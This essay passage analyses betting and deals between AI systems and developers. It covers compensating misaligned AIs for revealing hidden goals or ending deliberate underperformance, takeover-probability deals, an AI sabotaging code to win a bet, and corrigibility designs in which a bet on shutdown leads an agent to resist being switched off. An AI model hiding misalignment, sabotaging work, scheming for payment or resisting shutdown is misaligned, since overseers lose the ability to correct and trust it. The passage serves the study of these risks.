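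AI agents may make enforcement somewhat easier. Owners can record what an agent forecast before each order and what risks it was told to hedge, which is rarely possible with human traders. But a stated forecast may not be the reason for a trade, and an agent that knew about the rule could learn to describe its bets as hedges.

The case for consent is also weaker when an agent trades with someone else's money. Gilboa and colleagues find the argument for restricting bets most convincing for institutions such as pension funds. A fund can't excuse poor returns by saying it had adopted unusually optimistic beliefs on its members' behalf. An AI agent that bets its owner's savings on its own forecasts is in a similar position, unless the owner knows about those forecasts and has agreed to bet on them.

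## Whether an AI and its developer could bet against each other

Suppose an AI thinks a new drug has a 60% chance of passing its trial, and its developer offers to bet at even odds that the drug will fail. Because the developer chose the AI's training, can select what it observes, and can influence what it believes, the offer itself is evidence that the AI should refuse.

An AI with good forecasts can still lose, because the developer chooses which bets to offer. Suppose the AI gives 100 drugs a 60% chance each of passing, and exactly 60 of them pass. The developer already knows that 24 of the drugs passed and 16 failed. If the developer offers bets only on those 16 failures and the 60 drugs whose results it doesn't know, and the AI bets that each will pass, the AI will win 36 of 76 bets, or 47%. Any well-informed counterparty could select bets this way, but a developer can also question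 copies of the AI first to find out where their forecasts are wrong.

The AI also has to doubt the 60%. If the offer makes it think there is a chance *s* that the developer has misled it and that it will lose, its chance of winning falls to 0.6 × (1 − *s*), which is below one half once *s* is above 1/6. Rereading its evidence won't help much if the developer supplied all of it. Hanson's doubts about priors with arbitrary origins apply even more strongly when the other side of the bet chose where the prior came from.

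The developer has reasons to be suspicious too. An AI may know more than its developer about its own goals and past work, and it may be able to change the outcome of the bet. For example, it could bet that a program it is writing will fail a test, then make the program faulty.

### Deals that don't need a disagreement

Some AI safety researchers nevertheless want developers to trade with their AIs, mainly with misaligned ones, which have goals their developers didn't intend and may try to hide those goals. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* (Finnveden, 2025) suggests compensating such AIs for revealing their misalignment, or for ceasing to deliberately underperform on safety research. A developer could provide the compensation soon, for example as computing time, or promise the AI some control over resources in the distant future.

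Other proposals differ in when and why developers would pay. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* proposes paying AIs after the "singularity", an expected period of extremely fast technological progress, when checking whether they cooperated should be very easy. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* suggests giving AIs things they want that cost little, which might let them concentrate on work that is hard to check.

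In these deals the AI is itself one of the parties, whereas Critch and Russell's shared system makes bets between its two principals. The deals also don't require the parties to disagree about any probability. Finnveden starts with a case in which there is nothing to trade, because all humans act as one, all AIs act as one, and each side values resources in proportion to their amount, so one side's gain is the other's loss. But if AIs have different goals from one another, an early AI has its own reason to fear that a later one will take over.

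For example, suppose an early AI has a 1% chance of taking over the world, and a later AI with other goals has a 30% chance. The early AI could give up its attempt at takeover and help humans reduce the later AI's chance to 20%. In return, humans could promise it 3% of all future resources if they stay in control.

| | Without the deal | With the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Early AI takes over | 1% | 0% |
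| Later AI takes over | 30% | 20% |
| Humans stay in control | 69% | 80% |
| Early AI's expected share of resources | 1% | 2.4% |
| Humans' expected share of resources | 69% | 77.6% |

The early AI and the humans agree on every probability in the table, yet both gain from the deal, and the later AI loses. If the early AI thinks it has only a 50% chance of receiving what it was promised, its expected share is 1.2%, so it still prefers the deal.

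*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, discusses similar deals between countries and between individuals. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Forethought notes that none of these deals depends on the parties disagreeing about the odds. In its main example, two powers each have a 50% chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources and will otherwise have 1. If each values resources logarithmically, the gamble is worth as much to each as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would much prefer an even split, which gives each 5,000.

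Another of Forethought's deals works because the parties differ on whether resources are worth more in some situations than in others. Ava and Ben each have 50 units and agree that a certain moral theory has a 10% chance of being right. Ava thinks resources would do 100 times as much good if the theory is right as if it is wrong, while Ben values them equally either way. Ben promises Ava all 50 of his units if the theory is right, in exchange for 6 of hers if it is wrong. His expected holdings rise from 50 to 50.4, and the expected good that Ava can do rises from 545 to about 1,040.

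An AI has good reason to distrust its own forecast when its developer wants to bet against it. If the AI adopts the developer's forecast, neither side expects to gain from a bet based on their disagreement, but a deal based on sharing risk or on different goals is still worthwhile. The developer also has an obvious reason to propose such a deal, so the offer is weaker evidence that the AI's forecast is wrong. These deals pass the test of Gilboa and colleagues because both sides would want them under a single shared belief. The no-trade theorem doesn't rule them out because the parties start from an inefficient allocation.

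Disagreement can even prevent such a deal. If each of Forethought's two powers thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, the gamble is worth 631 units to each, so both will still accept 5,000. If each thinks it has a 95% chance, the gamble is worth 6,310 units to each, and the roughly 10,000 units available can't be divided to satisfy both. An overconfident AI and an overconfident developer could fail to agree for the same reason.

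Finnveden roughly estimates that if a leading AI company promised 10% of its equity for payments to AIs, the risk of an AI takeover might fall by about 0.14 percentage points. The estimate is small partly because Finnveden assumes only a 20% chance that AIs are misaligned and hide it, and a 15% chance that the promise would change an AI's mind.

### How much trust a bet requires

The AI must also consider whether the developer will pay. Suppose both stake 1 unit, the AI thinks it will win with probability *p*, and it thinks the developer will pay a lost bet with probability *t*. The AI's expected gain is

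*p* × *t* − (1 − *p*),

so it should bet only if *t* is greater than (1 − *p*)/*p*. An AI with a credence of 0.6 needs to think the developer has more than a 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds, chance of paying.

This assumes that the AI hands over its stake only if it loses. If the developer holds the stake from the start and keeps it when breaking its promise, the AI needs *t* to be greater than 1/(2*p*).

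| AI's probability of winning | Chance of payment needed if the AI pays only when it loses | Chance of payment needed if the developer holds the stake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 82% | 91% |
| 0.6 | 67% | 83% |
| 0.7 | 43% | 71% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 63% |
| 0.9 | 11% | 56% |

Finnveden gives the example of a promise that humans have a 50% chance of keeping, and suggests that an AI might discount it by another 50% because it can't be sure its evidence is genuine. That leaves a 25% chance of payment. At even stakes, the AI would then need to be more than 80% sure of winning to expect a gain from the bet.

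The developer can compensate for low trust by offering better odds, but its own forecast limits how good those odds can be. If it thinks the AI has a 0.4 chance of winning and intends to pay, it can offer up to 1.5 units against the AI's 1 without expecting a loss. At those odds, an AI with a credence of 0.6 needs to think the developer is at least 44% likely to pay. If the AI's trust is lower than that, no odds are acceptable to both sides. A very generous offer may also make the AI more suspicious, because the developer would save more by not paying.

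An AI has reasons to distrust a developer who offers it a bet. In Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Alexa Pan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, says that developers have a particular incentive to trick AIs into revealing misalignment. Developers also routinely test models in simulated situations without telling them, so the offer may be part of a test rather than a real bet.

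Finnveden and two collaborators have proposed that developers adopt formal honesty policies. A developer would mark genuine offers with a credible sign of honesty, and would compensate AIs it had deceived in safety tests. Transformer notes that this is difficult because many current tests depend on deception.

Finnveden also suggests transferring promised resources to a foundation set up to pay the AIs. That would make payment more likely, but the AI would still have to believe that the foundation exists. Small promises may be more credible, because keeping one might cost a developer less than faking convincing evidence that it had.

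An AI also can't legally own anything to bet with. Peter Salib, a law professor whom Transformer interviewed, argues that AIs should be able to hold property and make contracts, as companies can. Until the law allows this, the developer would have to supply both stakes, so if it won, it would only get back its own money.

### Bets that one outcome prevents anyone from settling

The trust calculation should use the chance that the developer will pay if the AI wins. For most bets, this is about the same as the overall chance that the developer will pay. But if an AI bets that its developer will go bankrupt, it will win exactly when the developer is least able to pay.

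A bet on an AI takeover is an extreme case of a bet that the winner may be unable to collect. Suppose the AI thinks a takeover in the next ten years has a 5% probability and the developer thinks it has a 20% probability. The AI could sell the developer a contract for 0.10 that pays 1 if a takeover happens in that time. Both would normally expect to gain. But after a takeover, the developer would probably have no way to collect and might have no use for the money, so it would be paying 0.10 for nothing. If the forecasts were reversed, the AI would be buying a contract that the developer couldn't honour.

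They could avoid this problem by turning the bet into a loan. The AI, which thinks a takeover is less likely, pays the developer 100 now, and the developer repays an agreed amount after ten years if there has been no takeover. Ignoring ordinary interest, the AI wants at least 100/0.95, or about 105, and the developer will pay up to 100/0.8, or 125. But the AI has to rely on the developer to repay ten years later. Even at 125, the loan is worthwhile to the AI only if it thinks the developer has at least an 84% chance of paying if there is no takeover.

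If the AI thought a takeover was more likely than the developer did, the developer would have to lend to the AI. This seems unwise, because an AI that planned to take over would be eager to borrow. It would not have to repay the loan if it succeeded, and the loan might help it succeed.

The deals described earlier don't have this problem, because the AI receives its payment only if humans stay in control. This gives it a reason to help prevent a takeover. In the example with the early and later AIs, the early AI's 3% is worth more the better it does this. A bet that paid the AI after a takeover would give it the opposite incentive if it expected to collect.

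Even a deal that both sides want at the start may collapse once one of them can take everything. Forethought points out that sanctions and reputational damage won't deter a country that can gain a decisive advantage by breaking an agreement. It suggests that rival powers could grow at the same pace, so that no single breach would be decisive, or could jointly build an enforcer. The first approach requires each side to see the other's capabilities, which may be difficult for a developer whose AI hides them.

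### Agents that act as if nobody will shut them down

The developer has the strongest position in a bet if it designed the AI to hold a false belief. Researchers have studied one such design as a way to control AIs. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, and warn that rational agents have a default incentive to resist shutdown. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person holding a detonator that will destroy an AI if it misbehaves. The AI would naturally try to seize the detonator, so Armstrong considers making it indifferent to the detonation.

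Another approach is to make the agent act as if shutdown could never happen, so that it has no reason to take control of the off switch. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, call this approach "ignorance". They note that Q-learners already behave somewhat like this, because Q-learners assume they will act optimally from then on and ignore the chance that someone will change their software.

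Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* that an agent that acts as if it will never be shut down will accept any bet against its own shutdown, just as an agent that believes a coin can only land tails will bet against heads at any odds.

Suppose the developer promises to pay the agent 0.01 if it is still running at the end of the year, and the agent promises to pay 1,000 if the developer has shut it down. The agent sees a certain gain of 0.01. If the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that it will shut the agent down, it expects to gain

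0.1 × 1,000 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 99.99.

The developer would expect a profit if the probability of shutdown were above about one in 100,000. It also controls the outcome, so it could shut the agent down and claim the 1,000. The agent would refuse to pay even 0.01 for a contract that paid it 1,000 on shutdown.

The false belief also affects bets on other events. Suppose an audit has a 20% chance of finding a fault in the agent. The developer will shut the agent down with 90% probability if the audit finds a fault, and with 5% probability if it doesn't.

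| | Shutdown | No shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Audit finds a fault | 18% | 2% |
| Audit finds no fault | 4% | 76% |

The agent considers only the right-hand column, where an audit finds a fault in 2 cases out of 78. It therefore acts as if the chance of a fault is 2.6%, and would accept 0.05 for a contract that pays 1 if the audit finds a fault. The contract is worth 0.20, so the developer gains 0.15 on average by buying it.

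Fudenberg and Levine's argument that losing traders eventually stop doesn't apply to the bet on shutdown. The agent collects 0.01 every year that it keeps running, and it loses only when it has been shut down and can no longer respond. Even if the developer later restarted it, the agent would accept the same bet again, because its design keeps its belief fixed regardless of experience.

### A false belief or an unusual goal?

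Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that an agent with accurate beliefs can behave in exactly the same way. Suppose an agent knows that shutdown has a probability of *z*, but its reward after a shutdown is a constant *c*, whatever else has happened. If *V* is its expected reward when there is no shutdown, its total expected reward is

*z* × *c* + (1 − *z*) × *V*.

The agent can't change *z* or *c*, so it does best by maximizing *V*. An agent that ignores the possibility of shutdown does the same. The agent with accurate beliefs therefore also accepts the bet. It knows it has a 10% chance of owing 1,000, but the debt doesn't affect its reward.

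This bet is speculative trade if the agent has a false belief, since the two sides are then betting only because they disagree. If the agent instead has an unusual goal, the two sides agree on the odds but want money in different situations, like Ava and Ben, so the bet passes the test of Gilboa and colleagues. The bets alone can't show whether the agent has a false belief or an unusual goal, as Duffie argues about beliefs and tastes in general.

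An agent like this may be more useful to outsiders than to its developer. If it manages a company's account, anyone who thinks a shutdown is possible could offer it a cent for a contract that pays $1,000 from the account if the agent is shut down. An employee with access to the off switch could guarantee the profit by shutting the agent down. A developer that used this design would have to stop the agent from making contracts linked to its shutdown, including indirect ones such as the contract on the audit.

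The design also assumes that the agent can't affect its own chance of being shut down. Suppose it can take a gamble that wins or loses 1 with equal probability, and can arrange for its developer to shut it down if it loses. It would then act as if it were certain to win.

Bets cause further trouble when an agent can influence an event that it isn't supposed to care about. In *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, an agent sends a courier to either Northland or Southland and bets on which will win. Whichever receives the courier has only a 10% chance of winning.

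| Courier goes to | Agent bets on | Payoff if Northland wins | Payoff if Southland wins | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

One might try to make the agent indifferent to who wins by requiring it to prefer any action that pays more in both outcomes, regardless of how the action changes their probabilities. The agent would then have to send the courier to whichever country it had bet on. But once the courier has a destination, the agent does better by betting on the other country. Its preferences are therefore circular, and it can't both follow the requirement and bet sensibly. The same problem would arise if the bet were on whether the developer presses an off switch.

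Even a small bet on shutdown could undermine an agent's indifference to it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses a theorem by Elliott Thornley about agents that can influence whether someone presses their off switch. Under six assumptions, such an agent will reliably try to prevent shutdown if it prefers what it expects from staying on to what it expects from being shut down. An agent that was indifferent before the bet would therefore start to resist shutdown if it stood to win a cent by staying on.

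Thorstad doubts that developers need such designs, because he thinks the existing evidence doesn't show that AIs would resist shutdown when their actions threatened a catastrophe. He also argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem make models perform much worse. For instance, an agent that didn't take possible shutdown into account would have no reason to leave notes for its replacement.

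### Using bets to find out what an AI believes

A developer might be willing to lose money to an AI in order to learn what it believes. It could supply the money and pay the AI according to a scoring rule, such as

payment = 1 − (outcome − forecast)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An AI that gives the event a probability of 0.3 expects to receive 0.79 if it says 0.3 and only 0.75 if it says 0.1. It always does best by stating its real probability.

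This requires less trust than an ordinary bet because the AI risks nothing of its own. If it thinks the developer is only 25% likely to pay, the expected payments for an honest and a dishonest forecast are both a quarter as large. The honest forecast still has the higher expected payment, but the incentive to give it is weaker.

However, the best answer does change if the chance of payment depends on the outcome. Suppose the AI expects payment with probability *t*₁ if the event happens and *t*₀ if it doesn't. If it believes the event has probability *p*, its best forecast is

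*p* × *t*₁ / (*p* × *t*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *t*₀).

For example, if *p* is 0.5 and the AI thinks the developer will definitely pay if the event doesn't happen but has a 50% chance of paying if it does, the AI should say 1/3. If the event is a takeover after which nobody would pay, *t*₁ is zero and the AI should say zero, even if it thinks a takeover is very likely. A developer therefore can't use this method to learn how likely its AI thinks a takeover is.

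The method is better suited to questions that the developer can settle soon and the AI can no longer influence, such as whether an outside audit will find a deliberate flaw in code that the AI wrote last month. The AI may know the answer, which would be a good reason to refuse an ordinary bet with it, but here the developer is paying for that knowledge. Finnveden expects most of the benefit of trading with AIs to come from key pieces of information, like how misaligned the AIs are, and less from continuing work.

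An AI with something to hide may still give a false answer. Suppose an honest forecast would expose a plan that has a 1% chance of gaining the AI something it values at 1,000,000. The AI would give up as much as 10,000 to keep the plan secret, so a scoring rule with a maximum reward of 1 won't persuade it to answer honestly. Rewards this small are more likely to work when the AI has little reason to conceal its beliefs.

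The payments could also encourage the behaviour the developer wants to detect. Transformer raises the possibility that an AI offered $5,000 for each piece of evidence of its past scheming might scheme and keep the evidence to sell. Asking only about past work reduces this risk the first time, but an AI that expects to be asked again can scheme in the meantime and save the evidence.

It is also unclear whether money motivates AIs. Transformer describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic offered Claude 3 Opus the chance to object to a task it didn't want to do. Some versions of the offer included up to $4,000 for causes the model chose. Claude accepted more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated the money. But offering money had no more effect than letting Claude take its objection to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare.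 If an AI doesn't value the payment, its forecast under a scoring rule is no more informative than an ordinary statement.

An AI's answers may also depend on the wording of the offer. Finnveden recommends checking whether a model makes the same choices across very different prompts, including some that suggest the developer hopes it will accept and others that suggest the developer hopes it will refuse. Training can also distort the answers if it punished the model for saying that it is misaligned. A developer that runs many consistency checks may decide that the answers are too inconsistent to justify payment, even though some copies of the model accepted the offer in good faith. Finnveden suggests stating in the offer that payment depends on these checks.
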